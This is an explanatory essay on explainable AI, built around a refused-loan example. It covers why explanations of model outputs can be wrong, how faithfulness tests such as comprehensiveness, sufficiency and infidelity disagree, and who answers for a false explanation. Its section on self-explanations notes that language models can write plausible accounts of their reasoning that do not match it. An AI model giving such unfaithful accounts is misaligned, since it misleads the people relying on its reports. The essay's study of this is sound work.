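# When an AI explanation is wrong, how it can be refuted, and who answers for it

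## What is an AI explanation, and why should it be possible to refute one?

An AI explanation is an account of why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular output, or of how the system works inside. People ask for such accounts because the models behind many current systems, especially deep neural networks, combine their inputs through so many parameters that nobody can follow the computation by reading it. The field that develops methods for explaining them is called explainable AI, or XAI. The name is fairly recent, but the aim dates back at least to the 1970s, when the medical system MYCIN had a significant component for explaining its advice (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*).

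Today, an AI explanation often comes from a second piece of software, called an explainer, which runs after the model has produced its output and estimates what caused that output. The explanation is a claim about the model, so it can be false.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learned model to estimate, from a loan applicant's credit record, how likely the applicant is to default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above a cutoff. One applicant has a short credit history, uses most of the credit open to her, and has fallen behind on payments in the past. Several lenders have also looked up her record recently because she applied to them for credit. The bank turns her down and writes that the principal reasons were the late payments and the recent inquiries.

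In the United States the bank has to send a letter of this kind, called an adverse action notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders have long used scorecards, which assign points to each characteristic of the applicant. Those points connect a poor score to identifiable entries in the credit record (*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, 2026). Some lenders have moved to more complex machine-learned models that have no such points, so they need an explainer to find out which entries accounted for the score.

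The bank is the provider of the explanation, the organisation that gives it to someone else and might have to answer for it. A provider need not have built the model or the explainer. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, cites a British survey in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. A provider may therefore be passing on an explanation of a system it does not understand well.

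The applicant is the recipient, and she wants to know why the bank said no. Others may want an explanation of the same model for different reasons. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto of open problems by researchers from several disciplines, mentions a data scientist who wants to make the model more accurate and a regulator who wants to know whether the bank's offers are fair.

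### What an explanation can look like

The British survey found that financial firms mostly use feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its importance to the output. For the refused applicant, the result would be a list of scores for the late payments, the inquiries and the short history, and perhaps a negative score for something that counted in her favour.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways of computing such scores. The simplest is to remove or alter one feature, run the model again and record how much the output changes. A method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on all of them and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simple model's weights are the scores. SHAP, another widely used method, uses a rule from game theory. It measures how much adding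 a feature to a set of other features changes the output, and averages that change over the possible sets.

The scores do not show which aspect of a feature mattered. Longo and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. If the attribution highlights a twenty-year-old's teeth, the viewer cannot tell whether the model responded to their whiteness or to the smile.

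A rationale names a set of features as important, without giving their scores. The bank's letter is a rationale with two features. Shanklin and colleagues describe an attribution for a model with *d* features as a vector of *d* numbers, and a rationale as a subset of those features. They say the usual way to turn an attribution into a rationale is to keep the *k* features with the highest scores. With *k* set to two, the letter leaves out the third-ranked feature, however close its score was to the second.

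A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input features that would have led to a different answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define it as the smallest such change, and they think it may suit ordinary consumers better than technical detail. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells him it would have approved him at £45,000. Different changes may each be enough to reverse the same refusal, so a provider who sends only one counterfactual has usually picked it from several.

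Attributions, rationales and counterfactuals all concern how the output depends on the inputs. A description of internal mechanism covers the steps between them. This description is easy to give for a decision tree, because it is just the path of if-then rules that the application followed. For a neural network, a researcher has to find components inside the model and argue that they do a certain job, for instance that one group of units responds to late payments and raises the estimate.

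Language models have added another form of explanation, the self-explanation, in which a model writes its own account of why it gave an answer. If the bank had asked a language model to decide on the application and then to explain the decision, the second reply would be a self-explanation. A chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes out before it answers, is also a self-explanation.

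But not everything a language model writes about a decision is a self-explanation. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote for an applicant in a dataset of German loans. A different model had scored the application, and Claude only turned the SHAP scores into prose. The letter gives the length of the loan as the main reason for refusal, 48 months against an average of around 18 among approved applicants. The researchers rated the letter as fully faithful because it got the predicted probability right and matched the values, signs and ranking it had to report. That rating tests whether the prose matches the SHAP scores, not whether the scores are accurate. If they misrepresented the scoring model, a letter that copied them perfectly would too.

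### Faithful, or only convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating two qualities that many researchers had confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness slightly differently, as accuracy about the model's *behaviour* for a particular input. The difference matters because anyone with access to the model can observe its behaviour by feeding it applications, but they have to infer its "reasoning process".

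The bank's letter is plausible because lenders are known to dislike late payments, but it is supposed to explain how one model produced one score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that heavy use of available credit is a familiar bad sign, but that finding it in the file is not enough to explain the decision. If the applicant's score actually depended on her short history combined with her heavy use of credit, the letter would be plausible but unfaithful. Martens and colleagues give a cruder example, in which the explanation cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. A faithful explanation can also sound absurd, as it would if a model relied on the hour at which people submit their applications.

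According to Jacovi and Goldberg, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. An implausible false explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

Whether people do better work with explanations is a weak test of whether the explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the better-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every explanation would be false. The example is artificial, but it shows why Sun treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps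 people achieve their goals, as a separate quality from plausibility and faithfulness.

The worry is greatest for self-explanations, because language models are so good at writing sentences that people find reasonable. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the imbalance between plausibility and faithfulness to how developers train these models, and adds that most evaluations of self-explanations also look at plausibility.

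### A wrong prediction is a different error

If the bank's model overestimated the risk and the applicant would have repaid, an explanation that correctly identifies what raised the estimate is a correct explanation of a mistake. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of failure, confident but incorrect predictions and explanations that are unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg draw a practical rule from this kind of distinction. Researchers should be able to explain a model's errors as well as its successes, so they should not grade explanations against what a human expert thinks the answer ought to depend on. Martens and colleagues draw much the same distinction between an applicant asking "why did the system deny me credit" and asking "why am I not credit-worthy".

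Either error can also occur alongside something correct, and Longo and colleagues describe both cases. A system may give good advice with an explanation that looks faulty or irrelevant, so the user rejects the advice. Or it may give bad advice with an explanation so persuasive that the user follows the advice, which Longo and colleagues consider perhaps the worse outcome.

The applicant needs a different complaint for each error. She can hardly prove that the prediction was wrong, because the bank did not lend to her and so nobody can see whether she would have repaid. The explanation is in one way easier to contest, because somebody with access can check it by running the model again, as long as the bank keeps the model and her application. If the explanation wrongly blames her payment record and nobody checks it, she may spend a year improving that record and then be refused again.

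### Refuting an explanation, and answering for it

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, so that making this observation would count against it. A falsifiable claim may still be true. Karl Popper used falsifiability to distinguish science from non-science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

If the bank's letter says "Your late payments played a part," almost no experiment on the bank's model could contradict it. If the letter instead says "Without the late payments, and with everything else unchanged, we would have approved you," a single run of the model with the late payments removed could show that the claim is false.

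In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability, in the sense used here, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In his view, an actor that cannot face consequences is only providing information. In the loan example, the bank is the actor, and the forum could be a court or a regulator to which the applicant complains.

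*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists two things a forum can use besides explanations: empirical evidence about a system's overall performance, and theoretical guarantees in the rare settings that people can specify precisely enough. Neither would show why the bank refused this applicant in particular.

Longo and colleagues link falsifiability to accountability in one of the 27 open problems in their manifesto. They write that people often request explanations to clarify who is accountable, but if an explanation is wrong, parties who contributed nothing to a mistake could be blamed for it. Yet it is unclear when an explanation is incorrect and under what conditions anyone could refute it. Without clear criteria, they argue, nobody can establish benchmarks for correctness, and it is hard to hold AI practitioners accountable for the accuracy of the explanations they supply.

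This argument concerns both who gets the blame for the decision and who answers for the explanation. Suppose the applicant believes the letter and takes up her late payments with the credit bureau that recorded them, when the real fault lay in how a software vendor had trained the model. The bureau now has to defend itself over an error it did not make. Meanwhile, the bank has sent a false explanation, and if nobody can show that it is false, the bank will probably never have to answer for it. Martens and colleagues similarly warn that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability" while the true reasons for a decision go without proper scrutiny.

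The manifesto argues all this without documenting a case of misplaced blame. Later work gives some support to its claim that criteria are missing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for financial regulators in 2025, found no universally accepted metrics for whether an explanation is correct or complete. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that researchers have plenty of criteria for faithfulness, but that the criteria conflict, so the same explanation can pass one and fail another. If they are right, the bank and its critics have to choose among tests and justify the choice, which may be easier for a particular use such as lending than for AI explanations in general. Whether wrong explanations escape refutation, and whether the wrong party is then blamed, depends on what people find when they test explanations and what happens when someone tries to hold a provider to one.

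## What makes an AI explanation wrong?

An explanation's reference object is what the explanation must match to be correct, and providers often leave it unstated. The bank wrote to its refused applicant that the principal reasons were late payments and recent inquiries. She could read this as a claim about how the bank's model responds to credit records, about the steps the model went through, or about what makes people default. The same sentence can be true on one reading and false on another.

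*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes naming this target the first requirement for a language model's account of a decision. Until someone names it, nobody can choose evidence for or against the account, or tell a successful explanation from a plausible story. A writer who names several factors must also state how they relate, for instance as rivals or as joint contributors. The bank's letter omits this, leaving open whether either reason would have been enough alone.

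A feature attribution is even vaguer, since it is only a list of numbers. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is unreasonable to call such a list an explanation until the numbers have been given a formal meaning.

### What an explanation can be wrong about

The model's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for different inputs, is the easiest reference object to check. Suppose the bank cited "employment stability", as in the example from Martens and colleagues, but its model had no employment field. Anyone with access to the model could alter the applicant's job history and would find that her score never changed.

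A provider can in good faith give a reason that the model never used. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The researchers included BMI among the features to be explained and computed Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores behind SHAP, using a version that fills in unknown features with values that usually accompany the known ones. BMI got some of the credit because it correlates with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues consider this useful for exposing a model that depends on a sensitive feature indirectly, but it would be false to give such a feature as a reason in a refusal letter.

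Some explanations describe a model's internal computation. Two models can produce identical outputs by different steps, so such an explanation can be false even if it predicts every output. Suppose a vendor tells a bank that its credit model calculates separate penalties for late payments and inquiries, then adds them. If the model actually counts all the negative entries together in a single step, the explanation is wrong, and testing the model on more applications might never reveal the error.

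An explanation can also describe the relation between the features and the target, which is what the model is trained to predict (here, whether a borrower defaults). If the bank tells its applicant that people with many recent inquiries default more often, it is making a claim about borrowers. That claim could be false even if the model relies heavily on inquiries.

Researchers mix up these reference objects too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a language model that assigned brain scans to imaging protocols. Removing the words highlighted by the heatmaps made the model perform much worse, but expert reviewers found that the maps often missed the clinically decisive concepts. The paper concludes that the maps frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. The evidence fits at least as well with the maps being accurate and the model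 relying on the wrong words.

The last candidate is the recipient's understanding. Suppose the two reasons in the letter did raise the applicant's estimate more than anything else, but the bank would have refused her without them. She clears her arrears, waits for the inquiries to lapse, applies again and is refused again. Every statement in the letter was true, but she came away with the false belief that fixing those two problems would be enough. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats correctness as a property of the explanation and understanding as a state of the user. By that distinction, the letter was correct, though the bank may still be at fault for how it worded the letter.

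### True of the formula, false of the target

Haufe and colleagues focus on the relation between features and target, and propose a minimum standard for it called the statistical association property. A feature attribution method has this property if a non-zero score *eⱼ* for feature *Xⱼ* always means that *Xⱼ* and the target *Y* are statistically associated, that is, not independent. An associated feature may still score zero, so even a method that scored every feature at zero would have the property. It is therefore necessary for their purposes but far from sufficient.

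Their simplest counterexample has two features. *X₂* is independent of the target *Y*, and *X₁* = *Y* − *X₂*, so *X₁* mixes the target with something irrelevant. The best linear model gives both features a weight of 1, because (*Y* − *X₂*) + *X₂* = *Y*. If *Y* = 1 and *X₂* = 0.7, then *X₁* = 0.3, and the model correctly outputs 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.

So *X₂* has as much weight as *X₁*, although *X₂* alone carries no information about *Y*. It cancels the irrelevant part of *X₁*. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

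The scores can look even odder than the weights. Chen and colleagues note that, for a linear model, one common version of the Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If both features average zero, *X₁* scores 0.3 and *X₂*, which has no information of its own, scores 0.7.

Someone who claims that *X₂* matters might mean either of two things, and the difference shows up when *X₂* falls from 0.7 to 0.2:

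| | *X₁* | *X₂* | Model output | Target *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody edits the input number *X₂* | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The quantity itself changes in the world | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Editing only the value of *X₂* halves the output, so the formula does depend on *X₂*. But the edited case cannot occur in reality, because *X₁* always equals *Y* − *X₂*. When the real quantity behind *X₂* changes, *X₁* changes with it, and neither the target nor the output changes.

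Afroogh and colleagues describe how a suppressor could get into a loan model. Age might come out as important even though it has no association with default, because the model uses it to adjust other features that do predict default. One such feature could be length of credit history, since five years is long for a borrower of 23 but short for a borrower of 60. If the bank then wrote that an applicant's age had counted against her, this could accurately describe the model's formula, but it would be false as a claim that age is associated with default.

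In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical example. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. Ignoring the noise, a reading of 125 fits both a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate and a diabetic patient who ate none. A big breakfast therefore makes diabetes a less likely explanation of a high reading, and Shapley values show carbohydrate as lowering the chance of diabetes. This is sensible when interpreting the test, but it would be absurd to take it as advice to eat more carbohydrate.

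### Which methods fail, and why faithfulness does not rescue them

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what popular methods output on a problem with two features and correlated noise. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues combine these results with earlier ones into a list of methods that credit suppressors:

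- Shapley values and two versions of SHAP, with the caveat that the result for Shapley values may depend on how the user defines the game
- LIME and counterfactual explanations
- gradients and integrated gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input
- LRP and DTD, which pass the output backwards through a network's layers and divide it among the inputs
- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and records how much worse the model gets
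- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies
- pixel flipping, which people generally use as a test of faithfulness.

Using a simpler model does not avoid the problem. The counterexample uses a linear model with two visible weights, about as transparent as a model can be, but a reader cannot tell what the weight on *X₂* is for without knowing how the data were generated. The same two weights would mean something quite different if the features were independent pieces of evidence about the target.

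Pixel flipping is on the list because of how most faithfulness tests work. The tester removes or scrambles a feature that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the model gets worse. If the tester replaces *X₂* with its average of zero, the output drops from 1 to 0.3. The explanation that credited *X₂* passes. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the tests share a blind spot with the methods, since neither takes proper account of how the features depend on one another in the data. (Faithfulness tests also conflict among themselves, which is a separate problem.)

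The test is right about the model, though, because this model does need *X₂*. Haufe and colleagues deny that faithfulness is enough for people's purposes, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries or deciding what to change in the world. In their hiring example, an auditor finds that a model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict how well someone will work, or to remove an irrelevant influence from another feature. An auditor would want to respond very differently to each, but the score does not distinguish them. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that, for an image model that used a watermark only to suppress noise, "correcting" the model would be unnecessary and might make it less accurate.

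The association property also has a gap, because some features matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a target that is the product of two independent coin flips. The example works if the coins count as +1 and −1, but not with the 0 and 1 that their notation implies. Knowing one coin then leaves the target at even odds, but knowing both determines it. A method that compares each feature separately with the target would give both coins zero importance. To keep the combinations but remove the false credit, Martin and Haufe calculate what would happen if someone set the other features by intervention. Breakfast then gets no importance for diabetes. The user has to know the causal structure of the data to do this, and a bank modelling default may well not know it.

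It is also unclear how often any of this happens outside constructed examples. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real datasets, but they support this with illustrations, such as a disease that depends on blood pressure when normal blood pressure varies with age. The earlier *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) was more cautious, calling the practical effect hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. It recommended simulations with realistic data for each application. The counterexamples prove that a non-zero score does not establish an association with the target, but they do not show how many actual refusal letters cite a suppressor.

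### The case for accuracy about the model alone

Chen and colleagues argue that a refused loan applicant needs an explanation that is "true to the model", because she is asking about the mechanism the bank used. They therefore prefer a version of Shapley values that breaks the correlations between features. This version assigns zero to any feature that can never change the model's output, so employment stability could not appear as a reason for the refusal if the model ignored employment.

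They tested this on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value, one that keeps the correlations between features and one that breaks them. Then they set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and measured the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much faster when they used the ranking from the version that breaks the correlations.

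This is weaker support than it sounds, because the experiment was almost certain to favor this version. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the score by the feature's weight times its distance from the average, and this version ranks features by that same quantity. The experiment also measured only the model's prediction, so it cannot show that anyone would have become more likely to repay.

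Chen and colleagues think the model is the thing to explain in most uses of explainable AI, but not all. A biologist, for example, wants to know about the genes, and the particular model is only a means to that. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the Shapley values that keep the correlations recovered more of those 40. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes the choice between being true to the model and true to the data as a well-known tension. It also points out that someone without access to the model can only get an explanation true to the data. An applicant's own expert would usually be in that position.

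The loan case is awkward for both views, because the bank's model is itself part of the world that the applicant has to deal with. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) discusses a bank that tells an applicant he would have got the loan with a salary £5,000 higher and two pets. If the model really works that way, the statement is true and he has a reason to get the pets, even though they wouldn't make him more likely to repay. But he could still be refused, because the statement assumes that everything else stays the same, and changing one thing tends to change others. If he moves to a better-paid job, for example, his time with his current employer goes back to zero.

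Haufe and colleagues agree that a developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know which ones the model uses, and that a counterfactual can correctly identify changes that alter the output. The remaining dispute is about what else people may conclude. Afroogh and colleagues note that words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" lead people to hear claims about real causes. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attributions support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, and people rarely state those assumptions.

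It seems right to judge a refusal letter against the model's behaviour, because the bank is explaining its own decision. Citing a suppressor therefore does not in itself make the letter false. But if the bank also offers the letter as advice on becoming creditworthy, or as evidence that its model assesses people sensibly, it is making a claim about borrowers too, which an accurate account of the model cannot support.

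### Failures that involve no false statement

*Why do explanations fail?* sorts failures by whether they arise in the system or in the user. It classes both wrong predictions and unfaithful explanations as misleading, but also describes many failures that involve neither.

Some of these failures are contradictions. Parts of a single explanation may compete. For example, the applicant's several open accounts may count in her favour while the inquiries made when she opened them count against her. Explanations may also be unstable, so that two nearly identical applicants get different reasons, or SHAP identifies different features when the bank reruns it with a new random seed. Two explainers may also be incompatible, as when LIME attributes the decision to the late payments and SHAP attributes it to the short history.

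A contradiction between two explanations is poor evidence that either is false. If the model's behaviour changes abruptly between two similar applicants, faithful explanations should differ. LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so they can disagree even when each is accurate about what it measures. A difference is harder to justify when only the random seed has changed, since the model and the application are the same.

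The remaining failures arise when a user misreads an explanation or cannot use it. An applicant who asks what to change may get a chart of SHAP scores, which does not match her question. A loan officer may distrust a sound prediction because an accurate explanation of it seems counterintuitive. The applicant may also form her whole opinion from the first reason listed, which is a biased inference under the typology.

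The typology assumes that methods defined by an explicit formula, such as gradient-based ones, work by design, and so it counts their explanations as faithful. This assumption is more troubling than any of the failures above. Haufe and colleagues call this kind of reasoning circular. They write that the researchers who introduced LIME never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance. If a provider can define "important" as whatever its software gives a high score, the software can never be wrong about importance, except through programming errors.

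### Is a false explanation still an explanation?

Some researchers want to exclude false explanations by definition. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared existing definitions as a step towards engineering standards. They first defined an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of the matter in question. Then they considered a traffic control system that gives an ambulance driver a route through a junction he cannot see clearly. Because the driver needs the information to be right, they changed the definition to "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding.

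This requires an explanation to follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, so the bank's letter could be true and still fail to qualify because nobody could prove it. An explanation must also help measurably, so the same letter might be an explanation for one applicant and not for another. Leue and colleagues concede that an explanation doesn't strictly have to be correct, but they include correctness because explanations based on false information are undesirable. They also concede that complete correctness is a problem for models of context, which have to idealise.

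Martens and colleagues cite a 2018 definition by Wachter and others, in which an AI explanation is an *attempt* to convey the internal state or logic that led to a decision, and an attempt can fail. Afroogh and colleagues put the word "explanation" in quotation marks. They argue that if a second, simpler model matched a black box completely, the black box would already be interpretable and need no explaining, so any such explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That may be true of a simpler model meant to stand in for the whole system, but it does not apply to a narrow claim about one decision, such as that the bank would have approved this applicant without her late payments. Running the model once without those payments can check that claim, however opaque the model is.

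The choice of definition changes what an applicant can complain about, but not whether the letter is accurate. Under the strict definition, a bank that sends a false letter has given no explanation, which would be useful to an applicant who is owed one. But she would have to obtain proof that the letter was true or false before she could tell whether she had received an explanation, and the bank has the model she would need to check it. If an explanation is only an attempt to explain, she already has one and can ask whether it is true.

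## Why can two tests disagree about the same explanation?

Two tests can both measure how faithful an explanation is to a model's behaviour and still disagree, because they run the model on different inputs. Suppose the bank and its refused applicant agree that the letter has to match the model's behaviour, and the bank lets an auditor run the model as often as he likes. He could remove the late payments and inquiries from her application and see how far the estimated risk falls. Or he could keep those two, replace everything else with an approved applicant's details, and see how much of the risk remains. The same letter can do well on one test and badly on the other.

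### Three measures of faithfulness

Both tests come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the snippets that support each answer. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the input *x*, where a higher score means more support for the output in question. For a refusal, that could be the estimated risk of default. If a rationale names the set of features *R*, then:

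- comprehensiveness(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)
- sufficiency(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good results. The first means the score fell a long way when the tester removed the named features, and the second means it hardly fell when the tester kept only those features. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a more sufficient rationale gets a lower number. With text, the tester can delete words, but a credit record needs an entry for late payments, so the tester has to substitute a value from some reference applicant.

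Infidelity applies to feature attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as

infidelity(*φ*) = E[(*φ*·*I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))²]

Here *φ* is the attribution and *I* is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. The tester multiplies each feature's attribution score by the size of its change and adds up the results to get the fall in the model's score that the attribution predicts. The tester then runs the model to get the actual fall, squares the difference between the two, and averages over many changes. An infidelity of zero means that every prediction was right.

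An explanation's infidelity score depends heavily on which changes to the input the tester draws. Yeh and colleagues worked out which attribution has the least infidelity under several choices. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, it is the gradient. When one whole feature at a time is set to zero, it is occlusion, which scores each feature by how much the output falls without it. When random groups of features are set to zero, with a particular weighting by group size, it is the Shapley value. In the last two cases, the attribution first has to be multiplied by the feature values. Yeh and colleagues present this as a framework that unifies existing methods, but it also means that the tester's choice of changes largely determines which explanation method scores best.

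Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of these three measures can contradict the other two. They build a small model with four on/off features and compare three attributions for the same output. One attribution predicts exactly what happens when any single feature is removed, so its infidelity is zero, but it ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Of the other two, one ranks first on sufficiency and the other on comprehensiveness. The model is fairly ordinary, since turning a feature on never lowers its score. Shanklin and colleagues also cite *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares faithfulness measures on tabular data, the kind that lenders use.

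### The refused loan in numbers

Shanklin and colleagues give an example that fits the refused applicant. They measure risk in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the estimated probability of default. Compared with an approved reference applicant, her short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the log-odds by 4, though either one alone has no effect. Her late payments add 3 and her inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. Her log-odds are therefore 9.5 higher than the reference applicant's.

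Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal letter with a method called Baseline Shapley, and the company later filed a patent application for the procedure. The method starts with the reference applicant's record, switches it to the refused applicant's values one factor at a time, and records how much each switch adds. It then averages each factor's additions over every possible order. The late payments always add 3 and the inquiries always add 2.5. The short history adds 4 if the heavy use of credit is already in the record and nothing if it isn't. The heavy use of credit comes first in half of the orders, so the short history averages 2, and so does the heavy use of credit. The late payments and the inquiries contribute the most, and they are the reasons in the bank's letter.

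But correcting the heavy use of credit alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons the bank gave. Suppose we add a cutoff to the example, and the bank refuses anyone more than 6 above the reference. Paying down her cards would bring her to 5.5, and the bank would approve her, but clearing up only the late payments would leave her at 6.5, and it would refuse her again. Shanklin and colleagues add that if the credit-use figure was a reporting error, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

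They don't score the possible letters for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but their figures are enough to do it. Four factors allow six letters with two reasons each:

| Reasons in the letter | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments, heavy use of credit | 7 | 6.5 |
| Late payments, short history | 7 | 6.5 |
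| Inquiries, heavy use of credit | 6.5 | 7 |
| Inquiries, short history | 6.5 | 7 |
| Short history, heavy use of credit | 4 | 5.5 |

The bank's letter is the best of the six on sufficiency and the second worst on comprehensiveness. The tests disagree because of the joint effect of 4, which requires two reasons to be present together. A letter that names only one of them gets full credit for the effect on comprehensiveness, where the tester removes the named reasons, but no credit on sufficiency, where the tester keeps only the named reasons. Measuring risk as a probability instead of log-odds would change the numbers but not the order of the letters, because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability.

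The same figures also show that infidelity can favor either of two explanations, depending on how many factors the tester replaces at once. The Shapley scores are 2 for short history, 2 for heavy use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. An explainer that removes one factor at a time would give 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, in the same order. If the tester replaces one factor at a time, the second list has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley list has an infidelity of 2. If the tester replaces all four at once, the Shapley scores add up to the actual fall of 9.5, so their infidelity is zero. The other scores add up to 13.5, which gives an infidelity of 16.

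### What the measures have in common

Shanklin and colleagues write all these measures in one general form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness(*e*) = *A*[*ℓ*(*s*(*x*), *s*(*x′*))], with *x′* drawn from *ν*

Here *e* is the explanation. The distribution *ν* determines the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs *x′* on which the tester runs the model. The assessment *ℓ* turns the model's two scores into a mark for the explanation. The aggregation *A* combines the marks into one number, usually by averaging them. The explanation must be used in choosing the altered inputs or in marking the results. A faithfulness specification is a particular choice of *ν*, *ℓ* and *A*.

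Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, removing the named reasons from the application, and its mark is how far the score falls. Sufficiency also makes one comparison, but it keeps only the named reasons and gives a higher mark the less the score falls. Infidelity makes many comparisons, and its mark is the average squared error of the attribution's predictions, with a minus sign in front. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features and correlates each group's total attribution with the fall in score it produces.

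Shanklin and colleagues put eight published measures into this form and required each new version to rank explanations exactly as the original did. The shared form makes small differences between the measures easy to see. An explanation does better on comprehensiveness if the score falls, whereas on PGI, which disturbs the top-ranked features, it does better if the score moves in either direction. Suppose an explainer wrongly listed the applicant's steady income as a reason for refusal. Removing the income would raise her estimated risk, which would count against the explanation under comprehensiveness but in its favour under PGI.

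The functional doesn't cover tests that change the model itself, such as retraining it without the supposedly important features. The tester also can't choose comparisons based on how the model responds to them.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness measures disagree because each correctly calculates a different quantity, and those quantities correspond to different claims about the model. The explanation alone doesn't settle which claim is meant. If the bank writes that the principal reasons were late payments and inquiries, it may mean that the score depended on those two, or that those two were enough to support the score. Similarly, the numbers in an attribution might predict the effect of changing each feature, or they might only rank the features.

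Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight measures share one standard of faithfulness rather than resting on rival ideas of it, because each judges an explanation by the model's scores on chosen inputs. But they admit a measure to the functional only if it works that way, so the measures share a standard partly because of how they were selected. A test that followed the steps inside the model would not qualify. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied, and within that limit their argument is convincing. The loan figures support it, since the six letters conflict without any miscalculation or noise.

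Researchers often test faithfulness without defining what an explanation is supposed to achieve. In *Position*, a paper calling for more work on the field's foundations, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Researchers claimed to evaluate faithfulness in 56% of the papers but formally defined an explanation's objectives in only 11%. These figures are rough because a language model read the papers, and its answers matched human ones in 88% of a sample of 25.

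### When explainers disagree at work

Practitioners had a related problem well before anyone formalised it, when they ran several explainers on one prediction, got different answers and had to decide which to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

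The interviewees said explainers disagreed when they gave different top features, put those features in a different order or gave them opposite signs. They did not count differences in the size of the scores, since nearly all of them thought scores from different explainers weren't comparable. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one explainer showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against the refusal.

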